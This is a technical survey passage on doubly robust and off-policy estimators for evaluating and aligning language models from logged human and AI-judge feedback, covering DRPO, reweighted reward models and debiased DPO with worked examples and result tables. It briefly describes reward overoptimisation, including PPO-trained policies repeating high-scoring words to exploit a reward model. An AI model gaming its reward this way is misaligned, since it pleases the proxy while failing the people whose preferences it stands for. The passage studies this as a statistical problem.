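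The average $\mathbb E_\pi[\log w]$ is the KL divergence between the two policies. When the reference policy generated the log, the RLHF penalty limits this divergence and so also protects overlap. Treating each token as a separate decision does not help, because the state is then all the text so far, which makes marginal ratios equal to cumulative ones.

One solution is to define the action more coarsely. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates a coaching system's choice of tool and style, not its exact words. With so few possible actions, clipping the ratios at 50 affected at most 0.29% of them. Because many users do not leave a rating, the doubly robust estimator for user satisfaction also divides by the estimated probability that a user leaves one. An analyst cannot use such coarse actions to compare two models that differ only in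 wording.

### Combining ratios with a reward model

Two papers from 2024 adapted doubly robust estimation to human feedback. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) uses logs of single texts with numerical ratings, such as votes on a website. Website users choose what they read, which can bias the ratings. For example, people who use hate speech are more likely both to read it and to rate it highly. Assigning texts to paid annotators at random avoids this problem.

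Lin and colleagues maximise the following estimate of a language model's value, where the $A_i$ are rated texts and the $\tilde A_j$ are extra texts from a fixed model $\pi_0$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(A_i)}{e(A_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat\mu(A_i)\big)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{\pi(\tilde A_j)}{\pi_0(\tilde A_j)}\,\hat\mu(\tilde A_j).$$

The second sum alone is the direct method, and Lin and colleagues show that it corresponds to RLHF, which relies entirely on its reward model. The first sum corrects the reward model's errors using randomly assigned texts. The reward model can then be trained on a larger, confounded dataset.

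Lin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta. In one task, the model learned to write texts that increase support for the Hong Kong democracy protests, using ratings from a randomised experiment. To spoil the reward model, they then reversed the sign of every rating in its training data. Training on the reward model alone gave significantly worse texts than before, while the doubly robust method improved slightly, which they could not explain.

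With the correct ratings, plain weighting beat the doubly robust method on this task, probably because the reward model predicted the ratings poorly. On a second task, avoiding hate speech, the doubly robust method did significantly better than training on the reward model alone.

The evidence has two weaknesses. First, GPT-4 judged which texts were better, but people agreed little with one another and only slightly more with GPT-4. Second, the weights were less certain than the theory assumes. If annotators receive texts from a fixed collection, every text outside it has zero probability, so overlap fails for most of what a language model can write. Lin and colleagues instead used text probabilities estimated by a model fine-tuned on the collection, so the guarantee for known propensities does not apply.

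In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) studied human rankings of language model responses. A logging policy produces a list of $K$ responses to each prompt, and a person ranks them by preference. A policy's value is the probability that the response it puts first is also the person's favourite.

Ordinary weighting uses the probability of the whole ordered list. Bhargava and colleagues noticed that the person's favourite depends on which responses are in the list, but not on the order in which the policy listed them. Their improved estimator therefore uses only the set $S_i$ of responses:

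$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\nu(S_i\mid x_i)}{\nu_0(S_i\mid x_i)}\,\pi(a_i^*\mid S_i,x_i).$$

Here $\nu$ and $\nu_0$ are the probabilities that the target and logging policies produce this set, and $a_i^*$ is the person's favourite. The last factor is the probability that the target policy puts the favourite first among these responses. If the target policy assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 to two responses and the person prefers the first, this factor is 0.75. A doubly robust version subtracts the reward model's prediction of this factor and adds the direct method's estimate.

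In simulations with a correct reward model, the set-based doubly robust estimator was the most accurate. Adding noise to the reward model's inputs made the direct method worse than weighting but affected the doubly robust estimators less.

The experiments also used 500 real prompts with seven responses each, with Phi-3 as the logging policy and mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3 as the policies being evaluated. With lists of more than two responses, set-based weighting was the most accurate, followed by the two doubly robust estimators, and ordinary weighting was the least accurate. With pairs, the direct method did well because people's choices were mostly close to even, so predicting 0.5 was nearly right.

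This test avoided huge ratios by rescaling each model's probabilities so that those of the seven responses added up to one, as if no other response were possible. The results support using sets instead of ordered lists, but they do not show that weighting works when a model can write any response.

### Refitting the reward model as the policy changes

During RLHF, the policy starts to produce responses unlike the ones people judged. The reward model's scores for these responses can keep rising while people's opinion of them stays the same or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. This is an example of the direct method's usual weakness, which is that its reward model can be wrong about actions unlike those in the logged data.

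Ackermann and colleagues proposed refitting the reward model on the same human choices, with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight for a pair is

$$\frac{\pi(a^+\mid x)\,\pi(a^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid x)}.$$

The developer then trains the policy against the new reward model and repeats the process. The method resembles the weighted regression in Kang and Schafer's simulation. It requires no new human labels, but the developer must know the reference policy's probabilities. The refitted model would be the best one in its class for the current policy's responses if data were unlimited, but with limited data the bound on its error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

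In the main experiment, Pythia 1B, a small language model, learned to summarise Reddit posts. A larger reward model, used in place of human judges, labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries and evaluated the results. The table shows how often the reward model rated the trained model's summaries above the dataset's reference summaries, for one random seed.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
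| Standard RLHF | 59.6% |
| Standard RLHF, with the KL reference moved to the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Reweighted reward model, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Reweighted reward model, three rounds | 71.7% |

Across three seeds, the average rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, and DPO reached 43.7%. The full method also beat standard RLHF with three larger language models on the same task. It did so again when GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the results. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three percentage points.

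The improvement is convincing, but the weights may account for little of it. After each round, the method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy, and this change alone produced about two thirds of the gain in the table. Ackermann and colleagues also flattened the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turned a ratio of 22,000 into 1.01, and a further adjustment brought it closer to 1. A pair that had become $e^{100}$ times less likely still kept about 90% of its weight.

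The table also has no row for refitting the reward model without weights, so refitting alone might account for some of the remaining four points. Every power that Ackermann and colleagues tried, up to 0.03, beat standard RLHF, but stronger weighting brought no consistent further benefit.

### When users choose the model

Developers also collect ratings from everyday use, where users often choose the model themselves. Suppose two models are equally good. Half of users are lenient and give either model an average rating of 0.8, while the other half are strict and give 0.4. If 80% of lenient users and 20% of strict users choose the first model, its average rating in the log is 0.72 and the second model's is 0.48, although both would average 0.60 if everyone rated them. Knowing every token probability does not remove this bias, because leniency, which the log doesn't record, affected which model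 users chose rather than the text the model generated.

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) combines such a log with a small experiment that randomly assigns users to models, and with the developer's reruns of every candidate model on stored prompts. These reruns have no equivalent in medicine, where a doctor cannot observe a patient's response to a drug without giving it.

The experiment provides a scoring rule $r^*(x,a)$, the average rating of response $a$ to prompt $x$. The reruns show what each model $m$ would write. Together they give the model's value for a prompt:

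$$q(x,m)=\mathbb E_{a\sim m(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,a)\big].$$

The confounded log is not needed for this formula, but it can make the estimated scoring rule more precise. The result holds only if the stored prompt includes everything that influences the response and the experiment covers the kinds of responses the models write. It applies only to single exchanges, because in a longer conversation users' hidden traits affect what they type next, and therefore what the model writes.

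Jin and Syrgkanis tested several ways of using the log on 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles. Another language model had scored the summaries, and they resampled these scores to create the logs and experiments. With 2,000 log entries and 20 randomised ratings, a method that pooled both sources had an average regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, with an average regret of 0.0121 compared with 0.0128 for the pooled method.

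They also used residuals from the experiment to make a doubly robust correction to each model's estimated value. The table shows the root mean squared error of these estimates with 20,000 log entries, averaged over experiments with 100, 200 and 800 ratings.

| Data used for the scoring rule | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Log and experiment pooled | 0.048 | 0.054 |
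| Experiment, with text features learned from the log | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| Experiment only | 0.084 | 0.161 |

The correction helped only when the scoring rule came entirely from the confounded log. An experiment with 100 ratings and 20 models has about five ratings per model, each with a weight of 20. The correction therefore adds a lot of noise, so it is worthwhile only if it removes a large bias.

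In a second test, on software repairs, the best method depended on the definition of quality. Features learned from the log, such as the size of a code change, were useful when the ratings rewarded tidy changes, but much less useful when the ratings mainly rewarded fixing the bug. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any choice of model with a live randomised test.

### Agents that act over many turns

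Language models increasingly work as agents that search websites, run code or do other tasks that take many steps. The ratio for a whole task is the product of the ratios for each action. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the whole-task ratios spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude across four sets of tasks.

The paper's alternative avoids ratios by learning a world model, a simulator of how the environment responds to actions. The new agent reads a simulated observation and chooses an action, and the simulator produces the next observation. A separate part of the model predicts the rewards. The developer does not need to know which agents produced the log.

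Liu and colleagues checked whether the simulator ranked agents in the same order as real trials did, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Averaged over six comparisons, the correlation was 0.82 for the simulator, −0.15 for a doubly robust estimator and −0.61 for importance weighting. Self-normalised weighting reached 0.48, but Liu and colleagues attribute its apparent successes to rounding errors that created ties.

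These correlations come from few agents, five in each of five comparisons and ten in the sixth. Most of the agents were versions of one another with different shares of random actions. In one comparison, the 95% interval for the simulator's correlation ran from −0.91 to 1. The test also checked only the predicted order of the agents, not the accuracy of their predicted success rates.

A world model is a direct method for sequences of decisions, so it has the same weakness as a reward model. If a new agent visits pages or runs commands that rarely appear in the log, the world model has little data for predicting what happens next, and its errors can build up from step to step. The estimate contains no weighted residual that could correct them.

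## Doubly robust preference optimisation

Lin and colleagues' method needs a numerical rating for every text, but developers mostly collect choices between two responses. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) developed a doubly robust estimator for such choices and a training method based on it, doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO). The estimator combines a preference model, which predicts which of two responses people will choose, with an estimate of the reference policy that generated the responses.

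### The probability of beating the reference policy

Each log entry contains a prompt $X$, two responses $A^{(1)}$ and $A^{(2)}$ that the reference policy wrote independently, and a choice $Z$, which is 1 if a person preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. Let $g(x,a,a')$ be the probability that people prefer response $a$ to response $a'$. The target is a policy's total preference, a quantity that Xu and colleagues take from earlier work by Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and others:

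$$p(\pi)=\mathbb E\big[g(X,A,A')\big],\qquad A\sim\pi(\cdot\mid X),\quad A'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid X).$$

This is the probability that a person prefers the policy's response to one from the reference policy. The reference policy itself has a total preference of 0.5. The definition does not require the Bradley–Terry model, because $g$ need not come from a difference in rewards.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a clear one and a vague one. The reference policy writes each half the time. People prefer the clear response to the vague one 80% of the time, and choose at random between two identical responses. The clear response therefore beats the reference policy's response with probability $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.8=0.65$, and the vague one does so with probability 0.35. A target policy that writes the clear response 90% of the time has a total preference of $0.9\times0.65+0.1\times0.35=0.62$.

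### Direct, weighted and doubly robust estimates

The direct method samples new responses from the target policy and uses the preference model $\hat g$ to predict how often people would prefer them to the logged ones:

$$\hat p_{\text{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{2}\sum_a\pi(a\mid X_i)\,\hat g\big(X_i,a,A_i^{(k)}\big).$$

The weighted estimator uses the importance ratio $w(x,a)=\pi(a\mid x)/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)$ and the recorded choices:

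$$\hat p_{\text{W}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac12\Big[w\big(X_i,A_i^{(1)}\big)Z_i+w\big(X_i,A_i^{(2)}\big)(1-Z_i)\Big].$$

Only the chosen response's ratio remains in each bracket, so the estimate is half the average ratio of the chosen responses. In the example, the ratio is 1.8 for a clear response and 0.2 for a vague one. People choose a clear response in 65% of all comparisons, so the estimate is $0.5\times(0.65\times1.8+0.35\times0.2)=0.62$.

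The doubly robust estimator adds a weighted residual to the direct estimate:

$$\hat p_{\text{DR}}=\hat p_{\text{DM}}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{w\big(X_i,A_i^{(1)}\big)-w\big(X_i,A_i^{(2)}\big)}{2}\Big(Z_i-\hat g\big(X_i,A_i^{(1)},A_i^{(2)}\big)\Big).$$

If people choose a response more often than the model predicted, and the target policy favours that response over its rival, the correction raises the estimate.

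The table shows the average estimates in the example. The wrong preference model predicts 0.5 for every pair, and the wrong reference policy writes the clear response 80% of the time.

| Preference model | Reference policy | Direct | Weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| wrong | right | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| right | wrong | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
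| wrong | wrong | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

All three estimators use each pair in both orders, once with the first response in the target policy's place and once with the second. One order would be enough for an unbiased estimate, but a noisier one. For example, when both responses are clear, the person is equally likely to choose either. An estimator that used one order would give that choice a weight of 1.8. With both orders, the weight depends on the difference between the two ratios, which is zero. With correct models, using both orders reduces the variance per pair from 0.68 to 0.15 for the weighted estimator and from 0.36 to 0.06 for the doubly robust one. Xu and colleagues prove that the doubly robust score with both orders reaches the efficiency bound.

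No term contains a product of two ratios, because the opponent is the reference policy and its responses are already in the log. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) derives a similar doubly robust score for any opponent. The weight in that score is the product of the two responses' ratios, so two ratios of 600 would give a weight of 360,000.

### How errors in the two models combine

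Let $\varepsilon_g$ be the root mean squared error of the preference model, and $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$ that of the ratio $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which should be 1. If $\psi$ is the score of one log entry with the true models, the mean squared error of the doubly robust estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\psi)}{n}+O\Big(\frac{\varepsilon_g}{n}\Big)+O\Big(\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}}{n}\Big)+O\big(\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}^2\,\varepsilon_g^2\big).$$

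The leading term is the efficiency bound. The next two terms are extra variance from imperfect models, which disappears as the logged dataset grows. The last term is the squared bias, which contains the usual product of the two models' errors and is zero if either model is correct. Efficiency in large samples requires these errors to shrink as quickly as they must for other doubly robust scores.

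The result assumes that the importance ratios have an upper limit, and that the developer fitted both models on other data or used cross-fitting.

### Three regret bounds

DRPO chooses the policy in a class that maximises $\hat p_{\text{DR}}(\pi)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the estimated reference policy. Without the Bradley–Terry model, its total preference falls short of the best in the class by at most an amount of order

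$$\beta+\sqrt{\frac vn}+\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}\,\varepsilon_g,$$

where $v$ measures the complexity of the class, like the VC dimension.

If the Bradley–Terry model does hold, Xu and colleagues can also bound the loss in expected reward and compare DRPO with two standard methods, DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm commonly used in the last stage of RLHF. Here $\varepsilon_r$ is the reward model's error, and $c$ is the smallest gap in reward between the best and second-best responses to a prompt.

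| Method | Limit on the loss in expected reward, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| DRPO | $\beta+\sqrt{v/n}+\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}\,\varepsilon_r$ |
| PPO | $\beta+\sqrt{v/n}+\varepsilon_r$ |
| DPO | $e^{-c/\beta}+\sqrt{v/n}\,/\beta+\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$ |

PPO trains on the reward model's scores, so it inherits that model's errors. DPO has no separate reward model, but it measures rewards relative to the reference policy, so errors in that policy affect it. If both errors are 0.1, the last term is 0.01 for DRPO and 0.1 for both PPO and DPO.

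These are upper limits, so a method with a lower limit need not perform better. Their constants depend on overlap, and PPO can have the lower limit when overlap is poor. Let $R$ be the largest importance ratio. In Xu and colleagues' proofs, the error term is of order $R\,\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}\,\varepsilon_r$ for DRPO and $\sqrt R\,\varepsilon_r$ for PPO, so DRPO's term is smaller only if $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$ is below about $1/\sqrt R$. With a ratio of 22,000, the reference policy's probabilities for whole responses would have to be accurate to within about 0.7%. The sampling term $\sqrt{v/n}$ also grows with $R$ for DRPO but not for PPO, which does not reweight the log.

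The limit for DPO is even less informative about real language models. Its proof assumes that the reference policy gives every possible response at least a fixed probability $\epsilon$, and the limit grows like $1/\epsilon$. With $10^{940}$ possible responses, $\epsilon$ can be at most $10^{-940}$.

Xu and colleagues argue that the limits are tight in some settings, and that DPO with a wrong reference policy has a loss that does not shrink to zero. But this is not true of every policy class. In the example with clear and vague responses, suppose DPO has unlimited data, can represent any policy, and uses a reference policy that produces the clear response only 20% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, the trained policy produces the clear response 80% of the time, compared with 94% if the reference policy were right. With $\beta=0.1$, both figures exceed 99.99%. A flexible policy can fit people's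 choices whatever the reference policy is, and with a small $\beta$ the reference policy then has almost no effect on the trained policy.

### When the reference policy is known

If the developer generated the responses and recorded their probabilities, the last terms for DRPO and DPO are both zero, so DRPO's protection against a wrong reference policy adds little. DRPO can still correct a wrong preference model, which PPO cannot do. A good preference model also makes DRPO's estimates more precise than weighting alone would.

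The protection matters more for public datasets whose responses came from an unknown model or several models. Developers then have to estimate the reference policy by fine-tuning a model on the logged responses. For a dialogue dataset, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on both the chosen and the rejected responses. This avoids the bias of training only on responses that people liked, but small errors per token still build up over a whole response.

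### Preference and reward can disagree

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a higher reward always means a higher chance of being chosen. The policy with the highest expected reward therefore also has the highest total preference, as long as the policy class contains the policy that always gives the best response. If preferences don't follow the model, maximising expected reward can conflict with maximising total preference.

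Suppose a short answer gives 60% of people a reward 2 higher than a detailed answer does, while the detailed answer gives the other 40% a reward 5 higher. If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses the short answer 88% of the time and the second group less than 1%, so people choose it in 53% of comparisons overall. Total preference therefore favours the short answer, although the detailed answer's average reward is higher by $0.4\times5-0.6\times2=0.8$. An ordinary reward model fitted to the pooled choices would also favour the short answer, so this problem is not specific to DRPO.

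Total preference can also depend on which model generated the log. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the reference policy produces C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each, always answering B gives the highest total preference, 0.58. If it produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, always answering C is best. The best answer changes even though people's preferences do not, and estimating total preference perfectly would not prevent this. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) instead keeps expected reward as the target and allows the link between rewards and choices to be unknown.

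### Clipping during training

DRPO needs no new human judgements during training, but at each step the developer samples two or three new responses to a prompt from the current policy. The algorithm favours those that are likely to beat the logged responses under the preference model. It also makes the chosen response in each logged pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. This second change is larger when the preference model assigned a lower probability to the person's choice, and it is proportional to the importance ratio.

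Xu and colleagues clip that ratio to between 0.04 and 2.5. Their summaries can be up to 128 tokens long, and a summary of that length reaches the upper limit if its tokens are on average only about 0.7% more likely under the new policy than under the reference policy. If they are 5% more likely, the ratio is roughly 500, and clipping removes more than 99% of the weight.

The trained policy does not maximise the estimator in the theorems, because the algorithm clips the ratios. The regret bounds assume that the ratios are bounded without clipping, so they do not cover this algorithm. Once the ratios are clipped, the correction removes only part of the preference model's error, even if the reference policy is correct. The lower limit of 0.04 also gives extra weight to responses that the new policy has almost stopped producing. Some clipping is unavoidable with ratios this large, and Xu and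 colleagues acknowledge that high variance may remain a problem when the two policies differ substantially.

The experiments may also violate the assumption that the preference model is trained on separate data. For the dialogue task, Xu and colleagues trained the preference models on the same dataset as the policies, and they do not describe cross-fitting. Overfitting may therefore have weakened the correction.

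### A test with a known answer

Xu and colleagues first tested the estimator on IMDb film reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model, to continue reviews from their first five words, and used it as the reference policy. An existing classifier scored how positive each review was. They converted these scores into rewards and drew artificial choices from the Bradley–Terry model, then trained a target policy with DPO. They calculated its true total preference, 0.681, by comparing the two policies' continuations of 25,000 other reviews.

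They ran 500 simulations with each combination of right and wrong models. The right preference model was the one that had generated the choices, and the wrong one returned a random number between 0 and 1. The wrong reference policy was GPT-Neo before fine-tuning. When both models were wrong, the error was much larger than in the other three cases and hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons. When both were right, it was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons.

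They repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model. The table gives the root mean squared errors, calculated from the published mean squared errors.

| Models | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Wrong reference policy | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.208 | 0.214 |

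The results support half of the double-robustness claim. The error keeps falling roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as it should, when the reference policy is wrong, but it levels off at about 0.13 when the preference model is wrong. If that remaining error were only sampling error, it would have fallen from 0.137 at 1,000 comparisons to about 0.08 at 3,000. A constant bias of about 0.12 fits the figures much better. Clipping is a likely cause of the bias, because Xu and colleagues limited the ratios to 100 in this test, and a random preference model leaves large errors for the weights to correct.

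### Summaries of Reddit posts

The first training experiment used Reddit posts with human choices between summaries. The policies started from a fine-tuned version of Pythia-1B. Xu and colleagues consider it a misspecified reference policy because its developers had trained it on a filtered part of the data. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two methods' summaries was better. DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model clearly beat both PPO and DPO, and also beat seven other methods, which Xu and colleagues describe as variants of DPO:

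| Opponent | DRPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| ORPO | 57.5% |
| cDPO | 63.5% |
| rDPO | 65.0% |
| RSO | 69.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% |
| CPO | 90.0% |
| IPO | 98.5% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO and its variants did poorly because the reference policy was misspecified. However, DRPO's advantage is hard to attribute to double robustness alone, given the result for IPO (identity preference optimisation). IPO and DRPO have the same objective with unlimited data and a correct reference policy, yet IPO lost almost every comparison. Xu and colleagues mostly used default settings for DPO and its variants, so poor tuning may explain some of the gap. Testing IPO tuned for this task, or DRPO without the residual correction, would have helped to separate these explanations.

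GPT-4o-mini, the judge, was instructed to prefer the shorter summary if it was clear and kept the main idea. This was meant to offset its known preference for long answers, but it favours any method that writes briefly, which may also have affected the results. The smallest win, against ORPO, is uncertain too. All seven win rates are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be with 200 comparisons each. If so, the 95% interval for the win rate against ORPO would be about 51% to 64%, before allowing for differences between training runs.

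### Helpful dialogue

The second training experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains human choices between chatbot responses. All policies and preference models started from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Xu and colleagues tried DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model and with a more general one that does not assume a single reward for each response. GPT-4o-mini was again the judge.

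With the Bradley–Terry model, DRPO won 57% of comparisons against PPO and performed about as well as DPO. The comparison with PPO is the most informative because both methods used the same reward model. DRPO's advantage may come from the residual correction, but the two methods also differ in their objectives and training algorithms. PPO tended to repeat high-scoring words when the reward model had trained for too long, so Xu and colleagues used one trained for only one pass through the data. That reward model predicted 72.1% of choices correctly. DRPO with the general preference model did best overall.

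They then tested the dialogue policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of more varied instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The benchmark normally compares each response with one written by GPT-4 Turbo, but the small models nearly always lost that comparison. Xu and colleagues therefore compared them with the fine-tuned model from before preference training, so the win rates are not comparable with published AlpacaEval scores. The figures below come from the slides for their conference talk, *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer responses. DRPO used the general preference model.

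| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 92.16% | 90.93% |
| rDPO | 86.89% | 85.71% |
| DRPO | 86.38% | 84.84% |
| cDPO | 85.05% | 84.28% |
| DPO | 83.90% | 84.09% |
| RSO | 80.62% | 79.50% |
| IPO | 78.29% | 78.88% |
| ORPO | 75.92% | 53.91% |
| CPO | 73.59% | 71.28% |

DRPO came third, only 2.5 percentage points above DPO and well below Dr. DPO, which it had beaten easily on summaries. Xu and colleagues note that Dr. DPO, rDPO and cDPO are designed for datasets in which some recorded choices are wrong, as is probably the case here. They expect DRPO to improve with a preference model that allows for such errors, but did not test this. Double robustness does not correct wrong labels, because the residual is calculated as if the recorded choice were correct. If errors reverse 10% of choices at random, a total preference of 0.62 becomes 0.596.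 Every policy's value moves towards 0.5 in the same proportion, so the best policy stays the same but is harder to identify from limited data. Errors that favour certain kinds of responses can change which policy looks best.

Later papers have added little evidence about how well DRPO works in practice. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), co-written by DRPO co-developer Chengchun Shi, restates the theory. Kallus cites DRPO among methods that are robust to misspecification. Neither paper independently replicates DRPO's results. Xu and colleagues used DRPO to train only models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and hardware limits kept them from testing it on much larger ones.

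## Biased AI labels and unknown preference links

DRPO treats each recorded choice as a human preference. But developers now get many labels from an AI judge, a language model that compares two responses, because its labels cost far less than human ones. If the judge's choices differ systematically from people's, training on them shifts the policy towards responses the judge would choose.

A second error can arise even when people make every choice, because standard methods assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry curve and real choices may not.

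The size of the bias in AI labels depends on the judge and the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias (a preference for longer answers) below 0.011 for all 21 judges it audited on one benchmark, but warned against generalising from that result. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges favoured longer answers, while one favoured shorter ones.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

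Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of answers, each with one long and one short. An AI judge picks the long answer 70% of the time. People label another 500 pairs of the same kind and pick the long answer in 225 of them (45%), while the judge picks it in 350 of the same 500 (70%). Pooling the 10,000 AI labels with the 500 human ones gives 69%, which is nearly as wrong as the judge alone.

The correction uses the 500 pairs to measure the judge's average error, then subtracts it:

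$$0.70-\frac{350-225}{500}=0.45.$$

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a bad judge reduces the standard error only slightly. If this judge disagrees with people on 29% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.0218, compared with 0.0222 for the 500 human labels alone. The 10,000 AI labels then help about as much as 20 extra human labels. A judge that disagrees on only 10% of pairs and picks the long answer 51% of the time would reduce the standard error to 0.0148, about as much as adding over 600 human labels.

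More AI labels cannot reduce this error to zero, because the correction still depends on 500 human choices. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that unbiased corrections of this kind generally have variance of at least order $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of human labels. It proposes keeping part of the judge's bias when human labels are scarce. With 20 human labels, unlimited AI labels and the better judge, its formula would keep about 55% of the bias. The root mean squared error would be 0.044, compared with 0.066 for the best unbiased correction and 0.060 for the judge alone.

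That calculation assumes the developer knows the size of the bias, which is 0.06 here. An estimate of the bias from 20 labels would have a standard error of 0.07. Frankel and colleagues tune the correction from the data during training, so with very few human labels the tuned correction may be far from the best one.

### Debiased DPO

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to preference training. It uses $N$ pairs with AI labels and a smaller number $n$ with human labels. The AI judge also labels the human-labeled pairs, so each of these has a human choice $Z_i$ and an AI choice $\hat Z_i$.

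Their first method, debiased direct preference optimisation (DB-DPO), corrects the DPO loss. If $\ell_i(\pi;Z)$ is the DPO loss for pair $i$ with choice $Z$, the method minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{j\in\text{AI}}\ell_j(\pi;\hat Z_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i\in\text{human}}w_i\big[\ell_i(\pi;\hat Z_i)-\ell_i(\pi;Z_i)\big].$$

The two sets of responses may come from different models, $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ and $\pi_{\text{H}}$. The weight $w_i$ makes the human pairs representative of the AI-labelled ones:

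$$w_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(A_i^{(1)}\mid X_i)}{\pi_{\text{H}}(A_i^{(1)}\mid X_i)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(A_i^{(2)}\mid X_i)}{\pi_{\text{H}}(A_i^{(2)}\mid X_i)}.$$

If the weights are correct, the average loss equals the loss from having human labels on all the pairs. The method therefore also relies on DPO's assumptions, including that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy class contains the best policy.

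When the judge and the person agree on a pair, the bracket is zero. When they disagree, it equals the policy's implied reward for the person's choice minus its implied reward for the judge's choice. A flexible policy can therefore keep lowering the loss by raising this difference on the few pairs where they disagree. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming bounded rewards, and in their experiments they trained for only one pass through the data.

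Under further conditions on the policy class, the loss in expected reward is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac vN}+\sqrt{\frac{v\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\,\|\hat w-w\|\right),$$

where $v$ measures the complexity of the policy class, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and $\|\hat w-w\|$ is the error in the estimated weights. The last term is a product of two errors, as in other doubly robust methods, and it vanishes if the developer knows the weights. But $\epsilon$ is the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response, so the bound is as uninformative for long texts as the one for DPO.

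### Debiased identity preference optimisation

The second method, DIPO, has the same target as DRPO, the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the reference policy's. It does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. The judge compares fresh responses $A_j$ from the policy with two responses from the reference policy, and the human pairs supply the correction:

$$\hat p(\pi)=\frac1{2N}\sum_{j}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\tilde g\big(X_j,A_j,A_j^{(k)}\big)+\frac1n\sum_{i}\frac{\omega_i^{12}-\omega_i^{21}}{2}\big(Z_i-\hat Z_i\big).$$

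Here $\tilde g$ is the judge's probability of preferring the first of the two responses. The weight $\omega_i^{12}$ covers the case where the first response stands for the target policy's and the second for the reference policy's:

$$\omega_i^{12}=\frac{\pi(A_i^{(1)}\mid X_i)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(A_i^{(2)}\mid X_i)}{\pi_{\text{H}}(A_i^{(1)}\mid X_i)\,\pi_{\text{H}}(A_i^{(2)}\mid X_i)},$$

and $\omega_i^{21}$ swaps the two roles. If the reference policy wrote the human pairs, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels and the weights are the same as DRPO's. Otherwise, the product of two whole-response ratios can be enormous.

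This version does not reach the efficiency bound, because the judge's yes/no label adds noise. Suppose a person and the judge would each choose the first response with probability 0.7, independently of each other. The difference between their choices has variance 0.42. Using the judge's probability of 0.7 in place of its choice reduces that variance to 0.21. Xia and colleagues therefore define a version that replaces $\hat Z_i$ with the judge's exact probability, and prove that it can reach the bound. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) also finds that keeping a language model's full probabilities can affect the efficiency of later estimates.

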